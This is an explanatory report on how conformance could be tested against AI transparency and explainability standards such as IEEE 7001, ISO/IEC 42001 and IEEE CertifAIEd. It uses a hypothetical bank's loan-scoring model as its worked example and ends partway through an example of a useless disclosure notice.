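# How conformance could be tested for AI transparency and explainability standards

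## What are transparency, explainability and conformance?

Transparency and explainability standards for artificial intelligence (AI) set out what people should be able to learn about an AI system: what it does, what data went into it, and why it produced a particular result. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association, publishes a standard solely on transparency, IEEE 7001. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish ISO/IEC 42001, on how an organisation manages its AI. The European Union has written transparency duties into law in its AI Act. Conformance testing checks whether a system, or the organisation behind it, meets rules like these.

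Transparency appeared in 73 of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, more often than any other principle, according to a survey cited in *IEEE P7001* (2021), a paper describing the draft of IEEE 7001. There is less agreement on what the word means. In *Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues compared seven documents, including the AI Act and several standards and guidelines. Almost all contained transparency requirements, but these differed in what information people should get and who should get it, and many were vague. At least two of the researchers read each document, a larger group settled disagreements, and they recorded an answer as "unclear" when they could not fully agree. They were deciding whether a document contained a given idea of transparency, which is easier than an auditor's job of deciding whether a system lives up to it.

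### A bank that scores loan applicants

A hypothetical bank has trained a machine-learning model on past borrowers' repayment records. The model combines about forty inputs, such as income, card balances, missed payments and time at the current address, into a score between 0 and 1,000. The bank refuses the loan if the score is below 600, unless a loan officer overrides the score.

The bank's documentation covers the model's purpose, training data, test results and known weaknesses. Its logs record the date, model version, inputs, score and final decision for every application. The bank also sends each refused applicant a letter with reasons. For one applicant, who scored 571, the letter lists high card balances and a short time at the current address.

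Readers want different things from this material. The applicant wants to know what went wrong and what to change. The loan officer needs to know when to distrust a score. An auditor compares the files and logs with a list of requirements, and a regulator wants to know whether the bank treats applicants lawfully.

### Rival definitions of transparency and explainability

*IEEE P7001* describes a draft standard in which transparency is the transfer of information "from an autonomous system or its designers to a stakeholder". A stakeholder is anyone with an interest in the system, from the applicant to an expert witness. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of some action or decision, and presented in a form and at a level of detail that are meaningful to the person receiving it. The draft counts a system as autonomous if it can make decisions itself in response to data, with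 more or less human involvement. The paper lists loan recommendation systems among its examples, so the bank's model falls within the draft's scope. IEEE (2022) published the finished standard, *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems*, in March 2022. According to its entry in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, the standard covers software as well as robots and vehicles.

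The same draft defines explainability as the extent to which a system's internal state and decision-making are "accessible to non-expert stakeholders". Explainability is therefore the part of transparency meant for people without technical training. It covers the applicant's letter but not the technical file that the auditor reads, which falls under transparency only.

ISO/IEC (2025) defines these terms differently from IEEE. Its technical specification on explainability and interpretability, TS 6254, defines explainability as a property that lets "a given human audience" comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour. That audience can be experts, so a chart that only the bank's data scientists can read could count as explainability under ISO/IEC's definition but would not under IEEE's. The specification also treats transparency as separate from explainability, whereas IEEE treats explainability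 as part of transparency. A bank's claim that its model is "explainable" is therefore hard to interpret unless the bank states which definition it is using.

Even related ISO/IEC documents word the definition of transparency differently. CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* (2025), the European edition of an ISO/IEC list of things worth disclosing about AI systems, defines transparency as appropriate information being "made available to relevant stakeholders". Its introduction says that stakeholders "receive" the information, although both passages cite the same clause of an older ISO/IEC vocabulary. TS 6254 adapts the vocabulary's definition, replacing "made available" with "communicated". Each verb calls for different evidence. A PDF on the bank's website would show that the information was made available, but to show that the bank communicated it, an auditor would need some sign that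 it reached the applicant. IEEE's definition also requires that the applicant be able to understand it.

IEEE's definition also includes the word "honest", which the ISO/IEC definitions lack and which *IEEE P7001* takes to exclude false or deceptive information. An assessor must therefore compare what the bank tells people with what the model does. The ISO/IEC definition of an explanation is looser on this point. TS 6254 separates a rationale, which identifies causes that affected the system's decision, from a justification, which is information sufficient to choose that decision, whatever the system actually relied on. Either one is an explanation if it is put in terms that humans can understand. Suppose the applicant's missed payments would have been enough for any lender to refuse the loan, but the model gave them almost no weight. A letter citing the missed payments would offer a justification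 but no rationale. It would count as an explanation under the ISO/IEC definition, but would probably fail IEEE's because it directs the applicant to something other than the cause.

### Auditability

Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) stress in *Can AI be Auditable?* that an AI system can be auditable without being transparent or explainable. They define auditability as the capacity of the system, together with the processes around it, to be evaluated systematically and independently against predefined standards. This capacity depends on documentation, traceable data, and access to logs and to the model's attributes.

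Perhaps nobody can follow forty inputs through the bank's model to a score of 571, but an auditor who has the logged inputs and the stored model version can still rerun the application and confirm the score. Conversely, a one-page scorecard with points that an applicant could add up by hand is easy to explain, but nobody can check a decision from March if the bank kept no record of which version it used then.

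The separation is not complete, because Verma and colleagues also say that transparency and explainability help make audits effective, and they list the opacity of complex models as a technical obstacle to auditing. The two positions can both be right, depending on what the auditor is checking. An auditor can establish what the system did from logs and a stored model, but establishing why is harder when nobody can interpret the model.

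### Who assesses what

ISO/IEC 17000, *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC, 2020), provides a general vocabulary, not specific to AI, for checking things against requirements. It defines conformity assessment as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled", and adds that the outcome can be negative. The "object" of the assessment can be a product, a process, a management system, a person, a body of data or a claim. For the bank, the object might be the scoring model, the procedure for approving new versions of it, the organisation's whole system for managing AI, or the loan officer's competence. Good results for one of these do not carry over to the others, so a bank with good procedures may still have an incomprehensible model.

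The vocabulary also sorts assessments by who performs them:

- A first-party assessment comes from the organisation that provides the object, or that is itself the object. If the bank hires a consultant to run an internal audit under its control, that is still a first-party assessment.
- A second-party assessment comes from someone with a user's interest in the object, such as a customer. Regulators who enforce consumer protection law belong here, according to ISO/IEC 17000, because they represent that interest.
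- A third-party assessment comes from a body that is independent of the provider and has no user interest.

These definitions do not treat regulators as outsiders, which surprises people who expect them to be the most independent party. The reason is that a regulator has an interest in the product. A consumer regulator, for example, wants it to serve consumers.

An auditor's independence affects how far others trust the result. Verma and colleagues report that outsiders do not regard internal AI audits as credible, partly because organisations conduct them in different ways and rarely publish the findings. But an internal team has the advantage of working on a system before the bank puts it into use.

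In everyday speech "testing", "auditing" and "certifying" a model are near-synonyms. In ISO/IEC 17000 they are different activities.

| Activity | Meaning in ISO/IEC 17000 | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Determining a characteristic of the object by following a procedure | A technician reruns 500 logged applications and counts how many scores match |
| Inspection | Examining the object and deciding whether it conforms, using professional judgement where the requirements are general | A specialist reads refusal letters and judges whether the wording is clear |
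| Audit | Obtaining relevant information and evaluating it objectively against requirements fixed beforehand | An auditor samples records to see whether the bank reviews the model every year, as its policy demands |
| Certification | A third party's statement that the object fulfils the requirements | An independent firm issues a certificate for the bank's AI management system |
| Accreditation | A third party's statement that an assessment body is competent, impartial and consistent | An accreditation body vouches for the firm that issued the certificate |

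Certification and accreditation are statements that somebody issues after an investigation by testing, inspection or audit, and they are only as good as that investigation. When the bank issues such a statement about its own model, it is called a declaration. None of these statements amounts to a legal guarantee by itself. They can also become outdated, because a bank that retrains its model in June has a different model from the one an assessor saw in May. Repeating the assessment systematically to keep a statement valid is called surveillance.

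ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025) sets requirements for the bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, and classes their work as third-party conformity assessment. The object they assess is a management system, so the certificate covers how the bank runs its AI work. The letter to the applicant with 571 points is at most a small piece of the evidence.

### What makes a requirement testable

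A conformance test is a defined procedure, with a pass criterion, that checks one requirement, and it can only be as definite as that requirement allows. It needs the pass criterion because a measurement alone does not establish conformance. If a technician finds that 496 of 500 scores match, somebody still has to decide whether 496 is enough.

ISO/IEC 17007, *Guidance for drafting normative documents suitable for use for conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC, 2009), recommends wording requirements so clearly and precisely that all readers interpret them in the same way. Drafters should state a result or outcome, with limiting values and tolerances where relevant, and a method for determining it. Any interested party, whether the manufacturer, a buyer or an independent body, should be able to carry out the test, and their results should be comparable.

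Here is a sentence about transparency that fails this advice:

> The bank shall make appropriate information about the scoring model available to relevant stakeholders.

The requirement is an ISO/IEC definition of transparency, reworded as an instruction but otherwise almost unchanged. The words "appropriate" and "relevant" make it hard to test. Under CEN-CENELEC's text, an organisation can weigh the costs and benefits of each disclosure, and some disclosures, such as proprietary source code, may be inappropriate. That discretion is sensible in a list of possible disclosures but unworkable in a pass criterion, because the bank can defend nearly any omission and two auditors can reach opposite findings in good faith.

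Compare a narrower sentence:

> Within five working days of each refusal, the bank shall send the applicant a letter naming the two inputs that lowered the score most, as calculated by the method in Annex A.

Now that the property is stated, an auditor could test it by drawing 200 refusals at random from the logs, finding the letters, checking the dates and repeating the calculation. The bank would pass if no more than two letters were missing, late or wrong. The fixed method matters because different ways of calculating how much each input contributed can give different results.

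Even this test can give different verdicts on the same bank. If 5% of all the bank's letters are faulty, the bank will pass on a random sample of 200 only about 0.2% of the time. It will pass about 24% of the time if 2% are faulty, and about 68% of the time if 1% are. The test is good at catching a bank with many faulty letters, but near the limit the verdict depends on which letters the auditor draws, and a second auditor with a fresh sample could honestly report the opposite result. Whoever sets the criterion has to decide how much risk of a wrong verdict to accept.

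*IEEE P7001* considers whether transparency as a whole can be treated this way, given that it is not a physical quantity like energy consumption. It argues that transparency clearly comes in degrees. After a crash, an accident investigator may find it impossible to learn what led up to it, or may be able to reconstruct a detailed timeline. A standard can therefore set thresholds, and IEEE 7001 defines levels for each group of stakeholders. An assessor decides whether the property that a level requires is demonstrably present. The argument shows that some systems are more transparent than others, but only having two assessors rate the same system would show whether they place it on the same side of a threshold.

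### Validity

A test can be perfectly repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. Validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. (The ISO/IEC term "validation" is narrower, and means confirming with evidence that something is plausible for a specific intended use.)

Suppose all 200 letters pass the test, which checks that they arrived on time and named the right inputs, as determined by a calculation. But suppose most applicants take "high card balances" to mean their total debt, and respond by paying down a car loan, which does nothing for the score. If the purpose of the rule was for applicants to understand their refusals, the bank has achieved checkbox compliance, meaning it has met the rule's wording without achieving its purpose.

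The calculation might instead be at fault. If the method in Annex A attributes the output to the wrong inputs, every auditor who repeats it will confirm the same error. The explanation would then lack faithfulness, which is the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually produced the model's output.

A letter that is easy to understand may not be faithful to how the system reached its decision. ISO/IEC TS 6254 notes that when someone wants to act on a decision, the explanation can pick out inputs that the person controls, and so favour comprehension over faithfulness to the system's inner workings. Suppose the short time at the current address accounted for most of the applicant's missing points, and the card balances for only a few. A letter that mentioned only the balances would be easy to follow and would give the applicant something to do. It would score well on a test of comprehension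 but lose marks on a test of faithfulness for leaving out the main cause.

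## What does IEEE 7001 test?

IEEE 7001 defines transparency separately for five groups of people who may need to know something about an autonomous system. For each group, it lists features that would help them, such as a manual, a data log or a function that answers "why did you do that?". An assessor looks for these features and reports the levels reached for each group.

### Five groups, each with its own scale

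*IEEE P7001*, whose lead author Alan Winfield chaired the working group that drafted the standard, describes what each group needs. Users, who are not experts, need a simple way to find out what the system is doing and why. The general public, including bystanders, are also non-experts, and they should be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine and what it records about them. Among the expert groups, safety certifiers need evidence of how the maker tested the system, and accident investigators have to reconstruct the events before an accident. Lawyers or expert witnesses then have to interpret the investigators' findings, perhaps along with records of how the company manages quality and ethical risk.

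Each group's scale runs from 0, meaning no transparency, to 5, the most that can be achieved. The drafters chose five steps as a compromise between fine detail and levels people can tell apart. Level 1 describes something that a well-designed system would already have or could easily add. The working group wanted to stretch designers, so the higher levels go beyond ordinary practice, and in 2021 some depended on unfinished research. The test at every level is whether the required property is "demonstrably present", with no part marks.

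*IEEE P7001* gives shortened versions of the levels for robots. In *Mind The Gap*, Schor, Norval and colleagues (2024) quote broader wording of the levels for users, which covers any autonomous system. They took it from the August 2021 draft and found no later changes that mattered for their work.

| Level | Users of a robot | Users of any autonomous system | Investigators of a robot accident |
|---|---|---|---|
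| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | Accessible information, with scenarios and general principles of operation | A device that records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | Interactive training material | A log of sensor inputs, user commands and outputs to the motors, with date and time |
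| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | A brief, immediate explanation of the latest activity | Level 2 in an existing open or industry format, plus the robot's high-level decisions |
| 4 | A "what would you do if…?" function | A brief, immediate explanation of the activity in a given situation | Level 3 plus the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context | Level 4 plus tools for visualising the log |

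The investigators' levels are cumulative, so a robot at level 4 also has everything in levels 2 and 3. For users, a designer may meet a higher level without meeting the ones below it, by offering the interactive visualisation instead of the manual, or a "why" function with neither. An assessor therefore has to list every user level a system meets, not just the highest.

Level 4 for investigators is much more demanding than level 3. IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes driverless cars that carried only simple event recorders. The data showed investigators what had gone wrong but not why. To log reasons, a manufacturer needs access to the control system's internal processes, which an ordinary software interface does not usually expose.

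### A teddy bear and a vacuum cleaner

The standard has two uses. A System Transparency Assessment records the levels an existing system has reached, with evidence for each. A System Transparency Specification sets the levels a planned system should reach, with a reason for each. *IEEE P7001* illustrates both with two invented products.

RoboTED is an internet-connected teddy bear with cameras for eyes, face recognition and a chatbot. An earlier ethical risk assessment, a structured search for ways a product might harm people, found that a child might become addicted to the bear or believe that it cares for them. It also found that the bear kept no event log, which made accidents nearly impossible to investigate. The transparency assessment assumes that the makers have since added one.

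The second product is a cleaning robot for hospitals and care homes, planned by a fictional company called nextVac.

| Group | RoboTED, as assessed | nextVac's robot, as specified |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Levels 1 and 2: a manual for parents, and an interactive online guide for parents and children | Levels 1 and 2: a manual on use and maintenance, and an interactive online guide |
| General public | Level 1: the bear announces that it is a robot when it starts up or wakes | Levels 1 and 2: lights and sounds show what the robot is doing, and the company publishes what data it stores |
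| Safety certifiers | Level 2: a toy-safety certificate, with descriptions of the system and how the makers validated it | Level 3: similar evidence, plus a simulation of the robot |
| Accident investigators | Level 2: a time-stamped data log | Level 3: a log that includes high-level decisions |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | Level 2: an ethical risk assessment they can consult | Level 4: quality management, ethical risk assessment and ethical governance, with audit trails for all of them |

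The specification also has to include a justification for what it leaves out. The nextVac specification does not require logged reasons because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn. Stating this reasoning is useful because anyone who disagrees with the choice can challenge it. By the same reasoning, a bank whose model learned from past borrowers would find it hard to justify omitting level 4.

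The table's level 3 rating of nextVac for investigators is not fully justified. That level requires a log that follows an existing open or industry standard, and *IEEE P7001* acknowledges that no such standard yet existed for robots in general. nextVac's specification for level 3 mentions the high-level decisions but not the log's format. The specification is only an outline, but the people who wrote the levels also wrote it, and an assessor with less at stake might have given level 2.

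### What "compliant" means

Under the draft, a system complies if it reaches level 1 for at least one group. This is a very low bar. *IEEE P7001* notes that practically every robot already comes with a manual, so nearly all of them would comply before any assessment.

The bank could comply by putting one sentence at the top of its application form: "An automated system will score your application." Level 1 for the general public requires a system to identify itself as an autonomous system at the start of an interaction, and this sentence does so. The model would still comply if the bank then deleted its logs and stopped giving reasons for refusals.

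The drafters consider it misleading to say only that a system "is compliant with P7001". They want people to describe compliance through the full assessment, covering each stakeholder group. A buyer who sees "IEEE 7001 compliant" in a brochure should therefore ask for the assessment table.

The table does not show whether the levels are high enough, which the drafters leave to an ethical risk assessment of the system and its use. They expect safety-critical systems to need higher levels than others. Each group's level is also independent, so a high level for certifiers does not imply a high level for users.

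### Presence and honesty

The standard's definition of transparency is stricter than its test. The definition requires honest and meaningful information, and the wording that Schor and colleagues reproduce adds that designers should avoid disclosures that are "technically true" but framed to mislead. But an assessor who follows the level test only has to establish that a feature is there.

In principle, dishonest information cannot count towards compliance, so a "why" function that gives false reasons would fail level 3, however well it works as software. But an assessor needs a way to discover that the reasons are false, and neither the abbreviated levels nor the two worked cases provide one. The evidence for RoboTED is a manual, a guide, a spoken announcement, a certificate, a log and a risk assessment. There is no record of anyone comparing the manual with the bear's behaviour, or asking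 a parent what they had understood from it. The bear is credited with level 1 for announcing that it is a robot, without any check on whether the announcement changes the mind of a child who believes that the bear cares for them.

This matters less for logs than for explanations. Investigators get much of the benefit of a time-stamped log just from having it, although they still have to trust that it is complete. An explanation can be present but wrong. When IEEE 7001 was being drafted in 2021, "why" and "what if" functions were beyond the state of the art in robotics, so a robot that had one would have been impressive. Today a developer can attach a language model to almost any system and get a plausible answer on demand, so the presence of an answer is now weak evidence of transparency.

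### The drafters' own list of limits

*IEEE P7001* describes difficulties in drafting the standard, several of which affect testing. The working group could not always foresee what a stakeholder group would want transparency for, which made it hard to decide what to require or how to measure it. Members also disagreed about whether raw information such as a log is enough, or whether people need it put into context. Context makes a log easier to understand, but the system then has to interpret its own behaviour, which can introduce errors and bias. Neural networks raise a similar problem, because someone can inspect every part of one and still not understand what it does.

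Disclosure can also cause problems. The paper cites 2020 work by Kaur and colleagues, who found that explanation tools made people overconfident in a model. Explanations can also conflict with security and privacy. RoboTED's explanations, for example, might reveal personal information about the child who owns it. The best medium is uncertain too, since a diagram or an alarm sometimes works better than text. Because the field was young, the drafters found it hard to judge what they could reasonably require.

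The drafters concede that the standard does not tell designers how to build transparency features, and that some of its higher levels call for techniques that were not ready for use, including ways of verifying systems that learn. They argue that assessing a machine-learning system against the standard is still valuable, "even–and especially–if" the assessment exposes gaps.

That reply holds when the assessor correctly marks a feature as missing. If the bank's table shows level 2 for investigators, a regulator can see that the logs contain no reasons. The reply does not help when the assessor gives credit for a feature that works badly, because the table then does not show the gap.

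More specific standards could tighten the wording. The drafters imagined a family of them, numbered 7001.1, 7001.2 and so on, for fields such as healthcare and driverless vehicles, but IEEE lists no active projects for their working group. Related work has continued elsewhere in the organisation. IEEE (2025) published a 40-page standard, IEEE 3152, on identifying human and machine agents, which covers similar material to level 1 for the general public. In April 2026 IEEE's working group on trustworthy AI approved the first draft of P8000.1, a method for assessing the trustworthiness of AI systems.

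### Scoring the bank

The bank from the first section is a fair test case because the standard includes a credit-scoring scenario. In that scenario, a loans company wants to explain its decisions to applicants, who count as the users. Schor and colleagues report that the standard recommends levels 1 to 3 for these users.

The bank does not meet level 1 because applicants never see its documentation, and the refusal letter explains one decision without giving general principles. It does not meet level 2 because it has no interactive material for applicants. A calculator that let applicants try a lower card balance would be one way to reach level 4, but the bank does not have one. It also does not provide the continuous explanation that level 5 requires.

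Level 3 requires a brief and immediate explanation of the system's latest activity. The letter is brief and concerns the latest decision, but it arrives by post days later. A strict assessor would not count this as immediate and would give the bank 0 for users. A lenient one would give it level 3, which is possible because the users' levels are not cumulative. The bank could avoid this ambiguity by showing the same text on screen as soon as it makes the decision.

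The loan officer is also a user, because the standard's definition covers people who interact with a system every day as well as those who do so briefly. The bank can therefore claim levels 1 and 2 for "users" by giving its officers a manual and a training simulator, even if applicants receive neither. RoboTED's level 1 similarly relies on a manual for parents. The bank's assessment should list applicants and officers on separate lines.

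For accident investigators, suppose that several refused applicants complain and someone has to find out whether the model went wrong. Although there has been no physical accident, IEEE's description of the standard gives a loan wrongly refused on the advice of a credit-scoring system as an example of harm. When the robot wording is applied to this case, the forty inputs correspond to sensor readings, the officer's override to a user command, and the score and decision to the motors.

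On that reading the bank meets level 1, since an investigator can replay any application using the logged inputs and the stored model version. It fails level 2, which requires a record with the date and time, because its logs contain only the date. A programmer could probably fix this in an afternoon. Level 3 would take more work, because the bank would have to find and adopt a recognised logging format. For level 4 it would have to log reasons, including the officer's reasons for any override. At present an investigator can see that an officer approved someone who scored 571, but not why.

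The result for applicants is level 0 or level 3, depending on how "immediate" is interpreted. The result for investigators is level 1, rising to level 2 after a small repair. Assigning these levels did not require checking whether card balances really lowered the applicant's score.

### What designers made of the levels

Schor and colleagues asked people who would have to implement the users' levels about them. Between September and December 2021 they surveyed 40 designers, a term the standard uses broadly to include developers, managers and buyers of systems. They then interviewed 22 of them for 30 to 45 minutes each. Every interviewee saw one of levels 1 to 3 and one scenario from the standard, either credit scoring or the moderation of videos on a hosting website. Twelve saw the scenario first and ten saw the level first, but the order made no apparent difference to their answers.

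Of the 22 interviewees, four thought the level they saw was appropriate, eleven thought it appropriate only under certain conditions, and seven did not think it appropriate. They were more critical of the level for credit scoring than for video moderation, and everyone who discussed credit scoring found the level incomplete, unrealistic or unsuited to the situation. One pointed out that applicants need to know what to do next, and that a bare explanation may frustrate them. Another imagined a malicious engineer who picks the most offensive of three or four true reasons for a refusal, which would still satisfy the wording of level 3.

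The credit-scoring result is weaker than it looks. The standard recommends levels 1 to 3 together in that scenario, but each interviewee judged one level alone, so it is unsurprising that many found that level incomplete. The sample was also small, mostly based in Europe and recruited largely through the lead author's networks. Participants gave opinions about short descriptions on slides and did not assess a working system. Schor and colleagues did not interview any loan applicants, and they say that they did not set out to evaluate the standard.

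More than half the interviewees said that the levels did not contain enough information to implement them. A software engineer with 30 years' experience considered level 1 and asked what kind of users it was meant for, what they needed to know, and whether they preferred videos or text. Without that information, he could not say whether he had provided "accessible information". An assessor applying the presence test would have to answer the same question.

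The survey also casts some doubt on the order of the levels, which the standard describes as typically more challenging at each step. Respondents found level 5 hardest, with 26 of 32 calling it difficult, and level 1 easiest. But 16 of 32 called level 2 difficult, compared with 11 of 31 for level 3 and 12 of 31 for level 4, so a higher level for users does not reliably indicate more effort by the designer.

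Eighteen of the 22 interviewees did not use standards when designing the parts of a system that users see, and ten did not seem to know what an official standard was. The final version of IEEE 7001 had not yet come out, so they could not be expected to know it.

### The CertifAIEd criteria

IEEE also runs a certification programme for AI ethics, CertifAIEd, which is easy to confuse with IEEE 7001. It covers transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. IEEE's specification of the transparency criteria is marked "NOT AN IEEE STANDARD", and its bibliography does not list IEEE 7001. It also has its own scale from 1 to 5, so a CertifAIEd score of 3 does not correspond to level 3 for users in IEEE 7001.

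The criteria consist of six "drivers", which promote transparency, and three "inhibitors", which get in its way. The drivers are:

- the organisation's governance and maturity
- clarity about how the system operates
- people's awareness that they are dealing with an AI system
- confidence in the system's behaviour
- accessible control and feedback
- efforts to maintain transparency over the system's lifetime

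The inhibitors are behavioural obfuscation (including attempts to deceive people), concern about liability, and the protection of trade secrets. The specification lists 28 requirements under these headings, of which 26 are mandatory.

An assessor first places the system in a low, medium or high impact class according to how much harm it could do, and the class determines how many requirements apply. The organisation then submits evidence. Evidence on governance includes an organisation chart showing who is accountable, and evidence on system behaviour includes logs of inputs and their outcomes. For the last driver, assessors can also interview employees, business partners and clients, which goes further than anything in the RoboTED assessment. Assessors look for critical findings against the mandatory requirements and give an overall score from 1 ("Does not meet requirements") to 5 ("Excels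 baseline requirements"). The usual pass mark is 3, but it can be higher where the risk is great.

The inhibitors are the most original part, because they address an organisation's motives for being opaque, but they are difficult to assess. For obfuscation, the evidence includes logs of behaviour that affects third parties and "no evidence of attempts to cover them up", but a successful cover-up would also leave no evidence. Under liability, one mandatory requirement is "Presence of transparency-related legal cases", yet the evidence listed for it is an absence of court cases. An assessor has to guess what IEEE wants, which is presumably for organisations to disclose any cases they have.

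Scoring also leaves a lot to judgement. The specification contains only the top of three tiers of criteria, but the score aggregates results from the lower two, so an outsider cannot recalculate it. The same five labels appear under every heading, with no description of what separates a 3 from a 4 for, say, a user manual. Every requirement also applies to developers, integrators, operators, maintainers and regulators alike, even when it fits the role poorly, such as requiring regulators to design a system that behaves predictably.

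The bank would get different feedback from CertifAIEd than from IEEE 7001. CertifAIEd requires the bank to let applicants opt out, for instance by speaking to a human, and challenge a decision effectively. The bank's letter mentions neither option, so these would be mandatory failures, which the users' levels in IEEE 7001 do not detect. But none of CertifAIEd's 28 published requirements obliges the bank to explain an individual decision. Unless the lower tiers fill that gap, the bank could improve its result by adding a telephone number for appeals, even if it removed the reasons from its refusal letters.

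## What does an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate show about transparency?

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers the organisation behind an AI system, whereas IEEE 7001 and CertifAIEd are used to assess a particular system. ISO's *Information technology* (2023), the official summary of the standard, describes requirements for an AI management system "within the context of an organization". A management system is the set of policies, objectives and processes by which an organisation runs part of its work. At the bank, it would specify who approves a new version of the scoring model, how staff assess its effects on applicants, and which records they keep.

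Each certificate must make this limit explicit by stating that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, a checklist from India's accreditation board for certification bodies, reproduces this rule for certifiers. The bank could announce on its website that it has a certified AI management system, but it could not print the certifier's mark on refusal letters as if the model had passed a test.

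Some certifiers disclaim more than that. EY CertifyPoint's *Spring 2026 Cloud QMS master certificate* (2026), which covers Google's quality management under the older ISO 9001 standard, offers no assurance "on the performance of the organization being certified".

### The controls that concern transparency

A control is an organisational measure, such as a policy or a record, whose existence and operation an auditor can check. Sigman (2025), in *ISO 42001*, counts 38 controls in the standard. They appear in Annex A, and a second annex gives guidance on implementing them. *ISO 42001 hub*, a guide by the software vendor ISMS.online, lists their titles, six of which bear directly on transparency.

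| Control | Subject | Evidence the bank might offer |
|---|---|---|
| A.6.2.7 | Technical documentation | A file on the model's purpose, design, test results and limits |
| A.6.2.8 | Recording of event logs | Logs of the date, model version, inputs, score and decision |
| A.8.2 | System documentation and information for users | A manual for loan officers and a notice for applicants |
| A.8.3 | External reporting | A web form for reporting harm, with the reports received |
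| A.8.4 | Communication of incidents | A plan for telling people when the model goes wrong |
| A.8.5 | Information for interested parties | A list of what the bank must report, to whom and by when |

None of the six titles mentions explaining an individual decision, and the standard leaves much of the content to the organisation. Thamer James' *ISO 42001 AI system technical documentation* (2025), a consultant's paraphrase, lists topics for the technical file, including acceptable error rates, validation methods and impact assessments. But the organisation decides which documents its customers, regulators and users need. *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls the standard "light on detail". Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* notes that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls".

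An organisation can even leave controls out, but it has to justify each exclusion. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, the organisation must list every Annex A control in a statement of applicability and record whether it is included or excluded. The bank might argue that it needs no channel for external reporting because applicants can already complain to a national ombudsman, and the auditor would have to decide whether to accept that.

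Two banks can therefore hold the same certificate with different sets of controls behind it. The certificate must give the version of the statement of applicability, but this helps only readers who can obtain the statement. Under the rules in NABCB's checklist, a certifier must disclose a certificate's status and scope to anyone who asks, though it can restrict access in exceptional cases. It does not have to release the statement of applicability, and it must keep most other information about the client confidential.

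### From scope to recertification

At the start of an audit, the bank proposes which activities the certificate should cover, and the certifier must ensure that the proposal includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. The bank must also declare any material it will not show the auditors, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier concludes that it cannot audit the management system adequately without that material, the audit cannot go ahead until the bank grants access.

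In stage 1 the auditors read the documents that describe the management system and judge whether the bank is ready for a full audit. Sigman, who manages ISO certifications at the certification firm Schellman, says this typically takes one or two days. The auditors write a report, which they use to plan stage 2.

Stage 2 takes about one to three weeks, depending on the scope. The auditors interview staff, watch them work and read records to check whether the bank follows its own policies and procedures. They might pick 12 changes to the scoring model from the past year and ask for the approval record that the bank's policy requires for each. They might ask a loan officer to show where the manual explains when to override a score.

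Auditors see only a sample. NABCB's checklist requires them to tell the client at the closing meeting that sampling introduces uncertainty, and to put a disclaimer in the audit report. How much they can learn from a sample depends on its size and on who chooses it.

If two of the 12 changes have no approval record, the auditors record a nonconformity (a failure to meet a specific requirement) and the evidence for it. They must not suggest a cause or a solution, because they would then be auditing their own advice at the next visit. The bank has to analyse the cause and propose a correction. The certifier must verify the correction of a major nonconformity before it grants the certificate, but for a minor one it only has to accept the bank's plan. A newly certified organisation may therefore still have known faults that it has promised to fix. People who did not take part in the audit make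 the final decision on certification.

The certificate lasts three years. The certifier returns for a surveillance audit at least once a calendar year, except in the year of recertification. These visits are shorter and cover only part of the management system, but they always include complaints, internal audits, changes and earlier nonconformities. According to Sigman, the auditors also recheck a sample of the Annex A controls. Before the certificate expires, the certifier examines the whole system again in a recertification audit. The certifier can also make short-notice visits to investigate complaints, and must suspend the certificate if the bank persistently or seriously fails to meet the requirements.

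### Who checks the auditors

ISO/IEC published ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025 to add AI-specific rules to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. ISO/IEC 42006 is stricter about auditors' experience than about any particular technical skill. Each auditor needs at least four years' full-time work in information technology or data protection and at least one year related to AI. Auditors also need 24 hours of relevant training and recent experience of at least ten audit days or three management-system audits. Together, the audit team must know every control in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001.

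The required knowledge includes risk management, data quality, bias and machine-learning methods, but not how to test whether a reader understands a document or whether an explanation is faithful to the model. A certifier could add specialists in either, but NABCB's checklist gives no particular reason to do so.

Experienced auditors were also scarce when the rules came out. A lead auditor normally needs to have taken part in three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but until the end of 2027, three audits of information-security management can count instead.

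A mandatory annex sets out how to calculate audit time. The certifier can divide the total among its team but cannot reduce it, and must add time if it needs to evaluate corrections. This protects the audit from the most obvious commercial pressure, to win clients by offering a shorter audit.

The impartiality rules address the same pressure. A certifier cannot advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, recommend specific products or solutions to them, or carry out their internal audits under another name. But the client still chooses the certifier and pays the fees, so a certifier known for being strict may lose business to a more lenient one.

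Accreditation is meant to stop certifiers from auditing too leniently. On NABCB's form, the certifier records where its procedures address each clause, and the board's assessors mark "yes" or "no" and add comments. This document review has the same weakness as stage 1 of the bank's audit, so accreditation bodies also watch certifiers conduct an audit. Sigman describes this "witness audit" as part of the accreditation process and says that accreditation bodies repeat the process every year.

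A firm can issue certificates without being accredited. Sigman recalls an organisation that claimed to be the first with an ISO 42001 certificate before the final draft of the standard had been released. Sigman works for an accredited certifier that competes with unaccredited ones, but the example supports the advice to check who accredited the certifier.

### How a useless notice can pass

Suppose the bank meets control A.8.2 with an "AI System Information Notice" for applicants, a 46-page PDF linked at the bottom of every refusal letter. The notice describes the model as a gradient-boosted ensemble, gives its accuracy on a test set, and lists all forty inputs under their database names, such as "UTIL_REV_12M" for card balances.

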